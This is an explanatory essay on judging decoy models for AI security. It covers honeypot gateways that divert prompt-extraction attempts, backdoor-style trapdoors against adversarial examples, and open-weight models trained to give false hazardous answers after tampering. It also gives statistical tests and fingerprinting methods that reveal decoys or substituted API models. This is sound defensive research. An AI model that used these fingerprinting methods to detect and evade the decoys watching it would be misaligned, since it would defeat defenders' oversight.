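# How to judge a decoy model: indistinguishability, credibility and viability

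## What decoy models are and what the three criteria ask

A decoy model is a machine-learning model, or a trap built into one, that imitates a real system in order to mislead an attacker. The attacker may waste effort on it, reveal their methods, or leave with something worthless. Decoy models are a form of what security researchers call cyber deception. The best-known example is the honeypot, a fake server that looks real enough for intruders to attack while the defender watches. *Deception for Cyber Defence* (Liebowitz, Nepal and colleagues, 2022) recounts how Clifford Stoll, an astronomer working as a systems administrator at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, showed in the 1980s how effective deception could be. Stoll followed a 75-cent accounting discrepancy to an intruder, then wrote a set of documents about a fictional defence project to keep the intruder online long enough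 for a telephone trace. Defenders later planted smaller decoys, such as single files, passwords and database records that no honest user has reason to touch, and have only recently begun to use models.

When a company sells access to a chatbot through an API, the interface over which customers' software sends requests, someone might use it to ask indirectly for the service's hidden instructions. The company could refuse the request or pass it to a second, cheaper model that imitates the replies of its main model, called the production model. In the second case, the sender sees an ordinary answer from the usual address. The production model never receives the request, and the company records what the sender tried and what they tried next.

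A decoy model can fail on any of the three criteria. It fails on indistinguishability if the sender notices that a different model replied. It fails on credibility if the sender doesn't believe the answer, even with nothing to compare it with. It fails on viability if it fools the sender but still isn't worth using, for instance because the company also diverts paying customers who asked innocent questions.

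### Three designs

*HoneyRoute* (Jin, 2026) describes a gateway for the chatbot case, placed between the public interface and the models behind it. For every request, a small language model with frozen weights converts the text into a list of numbers, and a separate miniature classifier for each kind of attack turns that list into a score. The gateway diverts the request when any score $s_d$ reaches the threshold $\tau_d$ calibrated for that kind of attack, that is, when $\max_d s_d/\tau_d \geq 1$. An attacker could split an attack into harmless-looking steps, so the gateway also tracks the scores across a session and can act when they build up, even if no single request would trigger it.

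Diverted requests reach one of two decoys. The cheaper decoy is a set of rules, with no model behind it, that picks replies from a library of prepared answers, varies the wording, and copies the production service's error messages and rate limits. It can also plant bait, such as a fake credential, which helps the defender trace the attacker. The more expensive decoy is a real language model from the same family as the production model. It uses the production model's chat template, the fixed format that wraps each conversation, so that its answers resemble the original's. It needs no bait because the defender records the entire session. The defender builds profiles of attackers from either decoy and uses them to retrain the gateway.

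The idea of sending attackers to a separate model is older than chatbots. *Using honeypots in a decentralized framework to defend against adversarial machine-learning attacks* (Younis, 2018), a master's thesis at Ryerson University, proposed a network of honeypots around an online machine-learning service. The thesis aimed to stop attackers from learning the service's labels and approximating its architecture, to lure them towards a decoy model with planted tokens, and to burden them with an infeasible amount of computation.

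*HoneyModels* (Abdou, Sheatsley and colleagues, 2022; first published 2021) puts the trap inside the working model rather than in a separate one. It aims to catch people who make adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so slightly that they look unchanged but cause a classifier to give the wrong answer. The defender generates a secret key that specifies which features of the input to alter (for an image, certain pixels) and by how much. The resulting pattern is a watermark. The defender adds it to a portion of the training images, gives those images wrong labels, and trains the classifier on the mixture, so the classifier learns that adding the watermark changes the class. Many attack algorithms follow the model's gradients, which show the small changes to an input that would move the output most. In a model trained this way, the gradients lead towards the watermark, so adversarial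 examples tend to contain it. For each input, the defender compares the features specified by the key with the watermark and uses a simple statistical classifier to decide whether to raise an alarm. The approach builds on *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019), which introduced deliberate weaknesses of this kind and called them trapdoors.

*Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026) is for models whose weights the developer publishes. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can't route their requests through a gateway or read logs of them. The paper assumes that an attacker will succeed in removing the model's trained habit of refusing hazardous requests. Before release, the developer simulates this tampered state during training and rewards the model for giving fluent, confident answers to hazardous requests, with a critical element of each rewarded answer false. Separate training objectives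 preserve the untampered model's usual refusals and helpfulness, so the false answers should appear only after someone tampers with the model. Not every answer has to be wrong. Russinovich reasons that acting on a hazardous answer takes time and money, so a source that is often wrong, and never marks where, loses its value to the attacker.

The original model differs between designs, and choosing the wrong one makes later comparisons misleading. For HoneyRoute, the original is the production model. For HoneyModels, it is the same classifier trained without the watermark. For Fool's Gold, it is the undefended model after the same tampering, because the attacker wants the answers that model would have given. Comparing a tampered Fool's Gold model with an untampered one would mostly measure the loss of refusals, which the attacker and defender already know about.

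### Where the criteria come from

Abdou and colleagues judged HoneyModels on viability, detection and indistinguishability. By viability they meant that embedding the watermark should not greatly reduce the classifier's accuracy. By detection they meant that the system should catch a high share of attackers while flagging few legitimate inputs. They applied indistinguishability to adversarial examples rather than to the models themselves. Examples made on the trapped model should be statistically similar to those made on an ordinary model, so that the attacker cannot work out that a watermark exists and avoid it.

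Indistinguishability and viability, the two borrowed terms, need broader definitions to cover the other designs. A sender who meets HoneyRoute's replica compares answers and has no adversarial images to inspect. In the general sense, indistinguishability is therefore how close to chance a stated attacker performs when trying to tell the decoy from the original. The definition of viability has to broaden further to include detection, because catching attackers is one of several purposes a decoy can serve, and it can do harm in ways other than reducing accuracy. In the general sense, viability is whether the decoy achieves its defensive purpose while keeping harm to the real service and its legitimate users acceptable.

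Credibility comes from a different line of research, on insiders who steal files. In *Baiting Inside Attackers Using Decoy Documents*, Bowen, Hershkop and colleagues (2009) at Columbia University placed fake tax forms, receipts and password lists among real documents. They listed seven properties that such decoys should have and formally defined each one. The table gives these definitions in words.

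| Property | What Bowen and colleagues require | Nearest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Believable | An attacker who holds one decoy and one authentic document picks out the authentic one no more often than chance | Credibility, but tested as indistinguishability |
| Enticing | The attacker chooses decoys as readily as the documents they came for | Viability |
| Conspicuous | The attacker comes across the decoy after few actions, ideally none or one | Viability |
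| Detectable | Use of the decoy raises an alert, ideally every time | Viability |
| Variable | An attacker who has seen earlier decoys, and knows they were fake, still cannot identify the next one | Indistinguishability |
| Non-interfering | Legitimate users reach their real documents as reliably as they did before the decoys arrived | Viability |
| Differentiable | The legitimate user can always tell a decoy from a real document | Viability |

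The believability test works like an experiment in cryptography. The attacker receives two documents, a decoy and an authentic one chosen at random, and tries to name the authentic one from their contents alone. A decoy is perfect when the probability of success is exactly 1/2. This test measures indistinguishability, and it leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by belief. An intruder who finds a single password file on a server has no authentic file to compare it with, so they decide whether it looks right and then either try the passwords or leave them alone. Bowen and colleagues also relied on this ordinary sense of belief when they reasoned that an attacker who takes the time to use a decoy credential must have found it believable. Credibility for decoy models follows the same sense and means how far an attacker accepts the decoy's outputs as real and acts on them, with or without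 an original to compare.

The last two rows of the table conflict with the first. A more believable decoy is more likely to confuse the person whose files surround it, which is why Bowen and colleagues wanted decoys to be obvious to the owner but not to the thief. Owners at least know their own files. A customer whom a gateway diverts by mistake has no similar knowledge to rely on, so a good decoy model will mislead them as thoroughly as it misleads an attacker.

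The division into three criteria is useful but rough, since five of the seven properties fall under viability, and it is not an agreed standard. The survey *Deception Techniques In Computer Security* (Han, Kheir and Balzarotti, 2019) lists several competing sets of properties. Yuill's set from 2006 includes plausibility and verifiability, Bowen's seven followed in 2009, and Juels added indistinguishability and secrecy in 2014. The survey concludes that most of these properties are "difficult to formalize and measure". Kahlhofer and Rass (2024) quote that conclusion in *Application Layer Cyber Deception without Developer Interaction*, which compares 19 ways to insert decoys into software. They leave believability and enticement out of the comparison because these depend on a particular decoy's names and contents, not on the technique that delivers it. They do rate how visible each technique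 is to an attacker, separately from the risk that it disturbs the real application. Work on decoys that run on language models has not produced an agreed standard either. *Honeyval* (2026), an evaluation framework for fake web services of this kind, cites the lack of a unified protocol as its motivation.

### How the criteria come apart

Indistinguishability depends on how the decoy compares with an original. Credibility depends on how it compares with what the attacker expects, whether or not they have seen the original. Viability is judged from the defender's side, and the attacker's opinion matters only where the decoy's purpose depends on it. A decoy can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

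If a company answers suspicious requests with an exact copy of its production model, no test could tell the two apart, so indistinguishability is perfect. But an attacker trying to reconstruct the model from its answers would get everything they wanted, and the decoy would fail. A close replica gives away less, but it still helps the attacker. Jin suggests using a same-family replica against extraction attempts, among others. That seems an odd choice unless the defender values the recorded session more than the answers given away.

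The tampered Fool's Gold model is credible but not indistinguishable from an undefended copy. Someone who has only the tampered model may find its answers entirely convincing, because the false element sits in otherwise normal prose. If they also have an undefended copy, they can compare the two. Russinovich accepts that a public clean copy of the model voids the defence.

A decoy can also be viable when nobody believes it. Bowen and colleagues pointed out that an insider may have to open a file to find out whether it is real, and that opening it can be enough to trigger the alert. A file with a tempting name would still work if its contents were unconvincing. Similarly, when an attacker floods a chatbot service to exhaust it, HoneyRoute's rule-based decoy sends short prepared replies that need no model. The production model can keep serving customers even if the attacker recognises the replies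 as canned.

An attacker may disbelieve even a faithful imitation. *Planning and Integrating Deception into Computer Security Defenses* (Almeshekah and Spafford, 2014) describes work by Rowe and colleagues, who made critical systems look like honeypots so that attackers would keep away. If attackers can doubt a real system, they can also doubt a perfect copy of one, simply because they were already suspicious.

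An attacker can also believe some parts of a decoy and not others. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), the defence sends confirmed attackers to an isolated copy of a web application stocked with fake secrets. In five runs, an automated attacker called ARTEX labelled one item a decoy but then reported another planted secret as genuine. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the attacker "detected the decoy" would have misdescribed all five runs.

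In Jin's account of HoneyRoute, two of the criteria conflict. Fidelity is the measured agreement between the decoy's responses and those the original would have given, and Jin uses it as a proxy for whether an attacker would notice the decoy. Traceability is how much the defender can learn from the exchange about who the attacker is. Bait raises traceability, but it adds words to the reply that the original would never have produced, and those words can mark the output as coming from a decoy. The replica avoids this problem by keeping its records on the server, where they don't alter the reply, but the defender then learns only what the attacker chooses to reveal.

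### What to settle before any test

None of the three criteria can be judged from the decoy alone. The same decoy can pass against one attacker and fail against another, so a tester has to specify four things first.

An evaluation should start with the decoy's purpose, because viability has no meaning without it. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study of fake credentials and other decoy assets as a defence against AI attackers, cites MITRE Engage, a framework that treats deception as planned engagement with defined goals. Decoys described in the same terms can have quite different goals. *OllamaDrama* (2026) reports on a fake language-model server built to observe attacks, so it succeeds when a visitor stays and tries many things. The isolated copy in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* succeeds if the real application is unharmed. HoneyModels is meant to raise an alarm. Fool's Gold raises no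 alarm, since released weights send nothing back to the developer, and it succeeds only if the answers the attacker gets lose their value.

A decoy's purpose also determines how elaborate it needs to be. In security research, low-interaction honeypots emulate the basic structure of a service, medium-interaction ones provide part of its function, and high-interaction ones provide all of it. Liebowitz and colleagues note that simple honeypots can be very effective at revealing a breach but do not hold an intruder's interest long enough to yield much intelligence. A defender who wants only an alert can therefore tolerate flaws that would make a decoy useless for studying intruders.

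The attacker's access also differs greatly between the papers. HoneyRoute's attacker sends requests and reads replies, but cannot see how the gateway scored them. The attacker in HoneyModels has the weights, the architecture, the training and test data and the output probabilities, and lacks only the secret key and the knowledge of whether a trap exists. In Fool's Gold, the attacker has full control of the released model and can sample from it without limit. A good result against the first attacker is therefore little evidence of how a decoy would fare against the other two.

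Access includes what the attacker knows about decoys in general. Bowen and colleagues ranked insiders on four levels. Those at the lowest level judge only by a first glance. Those at the second can check details against outside sources, for example by looking up whether a named person exists. The third level has the best tools and well-informed accomplices, and the highest is the privileged user who may already know that the system contains bait. Knowing what to look for can make decoys much easier to identify. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites a test in which an automated penetration tester correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its prompt listed specific clues, and in 19% when it did not. The two conditions used the same kind of honeypot and differed only in the prompt.

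Kerckhoffs's principle, long established in cryptography, holds that a system should remain safe even if the attacker knows how it works, provided that a key stays secret. HoneyModels follows this principle in theory, since its key is random and the attacker has to guess which features it names. Bowen and colleagues wanted the same for documents, so that knowing about the decoys would not help anyone find them, but they conceded that how to achieve this was an open problem. Almeshekah and Spafford are less demanding. They think deception is worth having, as long as it is not the primary defence, because it adds to the attacker's work until the attacker sees through it.

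The tester must then say whether the attacker has the original model or has used it. This is fairly easy to establish for published weights. Russinovich restricts the claim to a first release, in which the developer keeps the undefended version private and no undefended counterpart is in circulation. It is harder to establish for an online service. HoneyRoute chooses a model for each request, so an attacker whose first few questions look innocent will receive genuine answers and can compare later ones with them. Anyone can also open a second account. It seems safer to assume that attackers on a public chatbot have seen the original. Almeshekah and Spafford make a related distinction between naive deception, which becomes useless once someone has studied earlier deceptive responses, and intelligent deception, which looks like normal behaviour even to someone who has used the system before.

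Finally, the observation budget is the number and kind of interactions an attacker can have with the system before deciding whether it is real. Russinovich names "indistinguishability at the attacker's observation budget" as one of two requirements that recur throughout the literature on defensive deception, the other being that the decoy keeps some value after its disclosure. The kind of interaction can matter more than the number. Liebowitz and colleagues built a generator of fake software repositories whose code had to look right in a search result or a quick file listing, but did not have to compile. That may be enough to fool a thief who skims the code, but one who runs it needs only one attempt to discover that it is fake.

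Budgets can take other forms. Abdou and colleagues point out that their attacker can produce only a limited number of adversarial examples, and may never collect enough to see a statistical difference. Bowen and colleagues measured the budget in decoys, asking how many known fakes an attacker must study before they can recognise the next one. Russinovich lets the attacker draw up to 64 answers to the same question and combine them by vote. Russinovich separately specifies whether the attacker has no way to check answers, a verifier that marks candidate answers right or wrong, or an outside source of correct answers, and does not claim that the defence works against an attacker with an outside source.

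Once these four things are fixed, a test could contradict a statement about a decoy. For example, the statement could be that a replica is meant to keep extraction attempts away from the production model, and that an attacker who has used the real service for a week, sees only text replies, and can send 200 more requests will do no better than guessing at which model answered them. "The replica is indistinguishable from the production model" can't be tested in this way because it leaves those details out.

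## Testing statistically whether a decoy can be told apart from the original

A tester can check a claim such as "no better than guessing within 200 requests" by playing a game. A coin toss decides whether the attacker connects to the original or to the decoy. The attacker spends the observation budget and then says which system it was. After many rounds, the tester works out how often the attacker flagged decoys and how often the same attacker flagged the original. The difference between these rates is the attacker's advantage:

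$$\text{Adv} = \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{decoy}) - \Pr(\text{flag} \mid \text{original})$$

A detection rate means little on its own, because an attacker who calls every system a decoy catches all the decoys. Subtracting the false-alarm rate gives that attacker an advantage of 0, and gives an attacker who is always right an advantage of 1. If a fair coin decides whether the attacker sees the decoy or the original, the share of correct answers is $1/2 + \text{Adv}/2$. Attackers are right half the time about Bowen and colleagues' perfect decoy, so their advantage is 0.

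### How small differences add up

The advantage belongs to a particular attacker, and a more skilled one might do better against the same decoy. To find the ceiling, let $P$ be the probability distribution of everything the attacker could observe from the original within the budget, and let $Q$ be the same for the decoy. Any strategy amounts to choosing a set $A$ of observations to flag, which gives an advantage of $Q(A) - P(A)$. The best strategy is to flag exactly those observations that are more probable under the decoy than under the original. Its advantage equals the total variation distance between the two distributions:

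$$\max_A\,[Q(A)-P(A)] = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x |Q(x)-P(x)|$$

Suppose the original puts a bulleted list in 50% of its replies, the decoy does so in 52.2%, and they are otherwise identical. An attacker who sees one reply can do no better than to flag the system as a decoy if the reply contains a list, which gives an advantage of 0.022. Nobody would notice this difference by reading a few replies, but an attacker who counts lists over hundreds of replies could.

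The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence makes it easy to work out how fast such differences accumulate. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two systems give to a reply:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Over independent queries KL divergences simply add, so $n$ queries with a divergence of $\varepsilon$ each have a total of $n\varepsilon$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, puts the total variation distance at no more than the square root of half the KL divergence. Together these give

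$$\text{Adv} \leq \sqrt{\frac{n\varepsilon}{2}}$$

In the example of the lists, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.001. The bound on the attacker's advantage is 0.02 for one query, 0.22 for 100 and 0.71 for 1,000. At 2,000 queries it reaches 1 and no longer excludes any possible advantage. An attacker who counts lists would achieve about 0.18 after 100 queries and 0.52 after 1,000, so the bound is not very loose here. A tester can also use the bound to set a limit on the divergence. The advantage stays below $\delta$ over $n$ queries if the divergence per query is below $2\delta^2/n$. For an advantage of 0.1 over 200 queries, that limit is 0.0001, a tenth of the divergence in the example.

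The bound holds only if $\varepsilon$ is valid for the worst prompt the attacker could choose, because an attacker will look for the prompts on which the systems differ most. An average over ordinary customer questions may be far too low. In a conversation, where replies depend on what came before, $\varepsilon$ has to hold at every step, whatever the earlier steps were. The bound then also covers attackers who adapt their questions as they go. The distributions must include everything the attacker sees, such as response times, error messages and the token counts on a bill, as well as the text.

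The bound is also no help when the KL divergence is infinite, which happens if the original sometimes gives a reply that the decoy never would. This happens easily when both systems always pick their most probable word, since a single prompt that they answer differently is then enough to tell them apart. Measuring $\varepsilon$ can also be difficult. A defender who runs both models can sample replies from the original and average the log ratio of the probabilities, as long as the models divide text into tokens in the same way. A decoy that picks from prepared answers has no comparable probabilities. Since the bound is only an upper limit, a small value is reassuring, but a large one doesn't prove that any attacker would succeed.

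### How certain is a measured advantage?

In practice, testers usually have to estimate the advantage from trials. Suppose an attacker flags 24 of 100 decoys and 10 of 100 real systems. The estimated advantage is 0.14, and the attacker was right in 114 of 200 trials, or 57%. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is

$$0.14 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{100}+\frac{0.10 \times 0.90}{100}} \approx 0.14 \pm 0.10$$

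The interval runs from roughly 0.04 to 0.24. The attacker almost certainly does better than guessing, but the trial is too small to show whether the decoy is nearly indistinguishable from the original or is recognized by a quarter of attackers. Narrowing the interval to ±0.05 would take about 420 systems of each kind.

This formula assumes that the trials are independent. If one person plays all 200 rounds and learns from them, or if the same ten prompts recur, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives. The formula is also unreliable when counts are near zero. If an attacker flags none of 20 decoys and none of 20 real systems, it gives an interval of zero width, even though a true flagging rate of 14% would produce 0 out of 20 about 5% of the time. Exact or score-based intervals avoid this problem. No interval accounts for attackers who did not take part, so the result is evidence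 about this attacker and only a lower limit on what the best attacker could do.

### Why finding no difference is not enough

Suppose that in a smaller trial the attacker flags 3 of 20 decoys and 2 of 20 real systems. The difference is far from statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the decoy is indistinguishable from the original. The 90% interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.22, so the trial is compatible with a larger advantage than the one in the previous example. The trial had little power, meaning little chance of detecting a difference that exists.

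Liu and Gandy (2026) explain in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that a small sample may fail to reveal a real difference, while a very large one will almost always reveal some difference, however trivial, because no two real distributions are exactly equal. A tester who relies on an ordinary significance test can therefore make a decoy pass by collecting less data. Equivalence testing removes the incentive to do so. It assumes that the decoy and the original differ by at least a chosen margin $\theta$, and the decoy passes only if the data refute that assumption. Drug regulators and researchers have long used this approach to check that a cheaper drug works about as well as an established one.

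The simplest version runs two one-sided tests, one against an advantage above $\theta$ and one against an advantage below $-\theta$. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the advantage lies entirely between $-\theta$ and $\theta$. The lower limit matters because an attacker who flags real systems as decoys more often than actual decoys can do well by reversing their answers. If an attacker flags 12 of 100 decoys and 10 of 100 real systems, the 90% interval is about −0.05 to 0.09, so the decoy passes if $\theta$ is 0.10 but fails if $\theta$ is 0.05.

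The margin should depend on the decoy's purpose. If attackers leave whenever they flag a system, the advantage is the extra share of attackers who leave because the system is a decoy. If the defender can tolerate losing one more attacker in ten than the real service would lose, the margin can be 0.10. A decoy that only has to raise an alarm on first contact can have a much wider margin.

How much an attacker gains from flagging suspected decoys also depends on how common decoys are. If one system in ten is a decoy and the attacker flags 24% of decoys and 10% of real systems, as in the earlier example, only 21% of the flagged systems will be decoys. An attacker who avoids every flagged system would give up almost four real targets for each decoy avoided. Many attackers would not accept that, so an advantage of 0.14 might do the defender little harm.

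The tester should fix the margin before seeing any results, because it's easy to choose one afterwards that the trial would pass. The margin also determines how many systems the trial needs. If the attacker really flags 10% of both kinds of system, the trial needs about 155 systems of each kind to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.10, and about 620 with a margin of 0.05. Liu and Gandy propose calculating the margin from the data as the smallest difference that the test could detect with a chosen power. That helps the tester judge what a sample can detect, but it doesn't show how large a difference the defender can tolerate.

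### Maximum mean discrepancy and the HoneyModels test

Trials with attackers are slow, so researchers often compare two collections of outputs directly. A popular measure for this is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It turns every output into a list of features, averages the features over each collection, and measures the distance between the averages. The tester doesn't have to write the features out. It's enough to choose a kernel, a function $k$ that scores how similar two outputs are. With $x$ and $x'$ drawn from the original and $y$ and $y'$ from the decoy,

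$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The test statistic is zero if outputs from different systems are, on average, as similar to each other as outputs from the same system. To see whether a measured value could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the outputs between the two systems' collections many times and counts how often the shuffled collections give a value at least as large.

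The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can detect. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of a kernel that only records whether a piece of code passes its tests. Two models that fail equally often but in different ways would have an MMD of zero. A kernel that only counts exact matches would reveal any difference with enough data, but a small sample of long replies may contain no two that match, and the test would then detect nothing.

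Abdou and colleagues used MMD to test HoneyModels, which they presented at a military communications conference in 2021. They ran three attack algorithms on trapped and ordinary classifiers for handwritten digits and for small colour photographs. They then drew sets of 50 adversarial examples and calculated the MMD between two sets from the ordinary model, two from the trapped model, and one from each. They repeated this 1,000 times, drawing with replacement, and plotted the three distributions of scores. An attacker could detect the trap if some threshold separated the mixed comparisons from the other two kinds. In most cases the distributions overlapped heavily, and Abdou and colleagues concluded that the examples were indistinguishable.

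They wrote that the method "assumes the most powerful adversary", because a real attacker could make fewer queries. This is true of the 1,000 repetitions, but the simulated attacker is weak in other ways. Each score depends on only 50 examples from each side, yet Abdou and colleagues assume that the attacker has the weights. Such an attacker can run a private copy and make as many examples as their computer allows.

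The other weakness is the kernel. Abdou and colleagues used only a Gaussian kernel, which in its usual form scores similarity by the overall distance between two images and gives every pixel the same weight. A digit image has 784 pixels and a colour photograph has 3,072 values, and in the paper's detection experiments the watermark covered 10% of them. A Gaussian kernel can reveal any difference between two distributions given unlimited data, but with 50 examples it can easily miss a pattern confined to a few pixels. A classifier trained on thousands of examples might learn to recognise such a pattern. The attacker could build that training set, since they also have what they need to train an ordinary model for comparison. The secret key hides the watermark's location, but the classifier could learn it from the examples, because the watermark has to appear in them for the defender's own detector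 to work. Abdou and colleagues did not report trying such a classifier, so their work doesn't show whether it would succeed.

The test also compares only the products of an attack, not the models. An attacker with the weights can study the classifier itself, for example by comparing its accuracy and confidence on ordinary images with those of a model they trained cleanly. Abdou and colleagues' plots show accuracy falling as they mislabel more of the training data. They also reported overlapping plots with no error rates and no margin, so their conclusion rests on failing to find a difference, which doesn't show that there is none. The experiment was a reasonable first attempt in 2021, but it doesn't establish indistinguishability as the game defines it.

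### Finding out which model an API serves

Researchers working on a different problem have since developed much stronger tests. A customer who pays for a named language model through an API can't see which model replies, and the provider could save money by serving a cheaper one. The customer has the same task as an attacker facing a decoy, with the advertised model as the original and the substitute as the decoy.

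Gao and colleagues treated this as a comparison of two samples. They asked each system to continue 25 passages from Wikipedia, ten times each, and compared the continuations using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts agree. The test had a median power of 77% against altered versions of the same model, such as quantised ones, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Replacing the model altogether was easier to detect, with a power of 100% for every pair of models except some within the Llama family, where it was about 75%. The test could also detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when the examples were code and the test used Wikipedia. A decoy made by fine-tuning the production model may therefore also behave differently on text unrelated to the fine-tuning data.

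Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, needed only one reply from the API to each of 100 ordinary prompts. For each prompt, they generated 100 replies from a trusted local copy of the model and ranked all the replies by how predictable their words were to that copy. If the API serves the same model, its reply is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the test checks whether the API's replies cluster in parts of it. The test detected complete replacements and hidden system prompts well, but could not reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models tested. Zhu and colleagues also found that a missing space could mislead the MMD test. It flagged one provider's API every time when the API left out the space at the start of each reply, but only 21% of the time once they put the space back.

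Other researchers look for questions that each model answers in a stable and distinctive way. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to prompts such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", in four languages. Language models don't choose randomly, and their biases differ. Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner compared the frequencies of the answers with those from a reference copy and reported the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally common. It was 10.6% with about 120 one-word queries and 7.3% with the full set of prompts. These correspond to advantages of about 0.79 and 0.85.

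Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, got more information from each request by asking for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 in a single reply. They trained a classifier on several thousand such lists from 51 models. It identified the right model from one new list 92.7% of the time, compared with about 2% for random guessing, and from four lists 97.1% of the time. Most of the information was in simple statistics such as how often each number appeared, since a standard linear method that used only these statistics reached 91.3%. However, the classifier was trained on labelled examples from every model it had to identify. An attacker could collect such examples for a decoy that is a well-known public model, but not for one that the defender built privately.

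*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead tests what models know, using facts obscure enough that models disagree about them but not so obscure that the original's answer changes each time. The test measures agreement with the original, not correctness, so the original's consistent mistakes are useful too. Across 16 commercial models, it caught all 155 substitutions that would have been worthwhile for a dishonest provider, including all 12 within the same model family, and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of unchanged models. Sixteen checks are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a true rate of 17% could still produce none. A later 28 checks, on a set that included newer models, also raised no false alarms.

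Information outside the text can also reveal a substitute, though less reliably. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examines the prompt token counts that APIs report for billing. It concludes that matching counts are good evidence that two services divide and wrap text in the same way, but a poor test of whether their models belong to the same family. A rule that was perfect in development caught only half of the eligible pairs in held-out data.

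### Honest services vary too

Some decoys may be harder to expose than these results suggest, mainly because real services don't behave consistently either. Providers choose different temperatures, which control how randomly a model picks its words, and add system prompts or repetition penalties. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model and found that ten pairs differed more than some pairs of different models do. Some of those providers may have been serving something else, but the differences could also have innocent explanations.

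A test that ignores this variation will wrongly flag many honest services. When Fang and colleagues varied the system prompts, temperatures and reference material given to five models, the MMD test reported a substitution in 29 of the 30 cases where the model had not been replaced. Their own test reported none in those 30 cases and detected all 60 actual substitutions.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets each test's threshold high enough to accept a range of legitimate settings, then replaces 10% of the replies with another model's. With 200 requests, adapted versions of the MMD and rank-based tests caught none of the main substitutes. The paper's own method first estimates the temperature that best fits the whole batch, to account for changes that affect every reply. It then counts the replies that are still very unlikely under the advertised model. This method caught the main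 substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the length of the replies, and flagged each of 26 honest services at most 7% of the time.

| Work | Signal | Requests or questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Agreement between texts, position by position | 250 requests | Median power of 77% against altered versions of the same model |
| Zhu and colleagues | Rank of each reply among local replies | 100 requests | Detects replaced models, but not 8-bit versions of two models |
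| Bruckner | Frequencies of one-word answers | About 120 requests | Equal error rate of 10.6% |
| Meng and colleagues | A list of 294 "random" numbers | 1 request | Names the right model out of 51 in 92.7% of cases |
| Fang and colleagues | Obscure facts and stable mistakes | 105 to 681 questions | 155 of 155 substitutions caught, 0 of 16 false alarms |
| Mei and colleagues | Replies that surprise the advertised model | 200 requests | Catches the main substitutes 33% to 100% of the time when they give 10% of replies |

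The results are not directly comparable, because identifying a model from a list of 51 is a different task from detecting that a tenth of the replies come from a different source.

Honest services vary, so the real systems in the distinguishing game should vary as much as those services do. If the tester compares the decoy with only one frozen copy of the original, the attacker may appear to have a large advantage that would disappear against a live service with updates and changing settings. The tester should include the legitimate variations that an attacker could plausibly encounter, and count a false positive whenever the attacker flags one of them as a decoy.

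### Using these tests on a decoy

Even with this allowance, a decoy from a different model family is unlikely to fool a determined attacker who has used the original. The tests by Bruckner, by Fang and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues need only replies from the original, which anyone can collect from a public chatbot. A few hundred requests are enough for most of these tests, and they cost very little. Fang and colleagues estimate that one audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67 once the questions are prepared. The methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Mei and colleagues also need the original's weights, so they are a threat mainly when the original is an open model.

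A model from the same family is a better choice, but it can still be detected. Mei and colleagues detected smaller or cheaper siblings of the advertised model at least 73% of the time when the siblings supplied only a tenth of 200 replies. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. When replies were long, the deployment on the developer's own platform was detected at most 7% of the time, even when it supplied a quarter of 400 replies. Another provider's deployment of the same release was detected 69% of the time when it supplied a tenth of 200 replies, so the way a defender serves a decoy can matter as much as which model they choose. A quantised copy may be even closer to the original, given how poorly the rank-based test did against 8-bit versions. However, both a same-family model and a quantised copy still give the attacker useful answers.

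With a gateway such as HoneyRoute, the attacker also has to get the test questions to the decoy. A request for a random number looks harmless, so the gateway would probably send it to the production model, which the attacker would correctly identify. To test the decoy, they would have to put the question inside a request that the gateway diverts. A tester should do the same, because the production model would probably answer questions sent on their own, making the decoy seem indistinguishable from the original.

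An attacker who sends a mixture of requests may receive replies from both the decoy and the production model. In simulations, Fang and colleagues could detect such a mixture 95% of the time, using two rounds of questions, once a much cheaper substitute gave 15% to 34% of the replies. Substitutes of similar quality had to give 22% to 55% of the replies to be detected as often. A gateway that diverts only a few requests is therefore harder to expose than one that diverts a whole session, but it lets more of the attack reach the production model.

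A defender could beat a published list of identification questions by recognising them and forwarding them to the original. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't secure against a provider who can recognise every question. But they can easily generate new questions and phrase them in many ways, and Bruckner's prompts can also take any number of forms. Bruckner argues that matching a model's answers to arbitrary everyday questions amounts to running the model. That seems right for a defender who wants to match every answer, but a decoy only has to match the answers to questions attackers ask.

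Before deployment, a defender can treat each of these methods as an attacker in the distinguishing game. The defender should choose the strongest method and set its threshold on one set of trials, then measure its advantage on a fresh set. Otherwise, luck will make the best of several methods look better than it is. The token-count rule's failure on new data shows how large this error can be. The equivalence test should then use the fresh trials and the margin chosen at the start. Even if the decoy fails, attackers who notice a different model may not recognise it as a trap, because providers also change models to save money.

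## Comparing the decoy's answers with the original's

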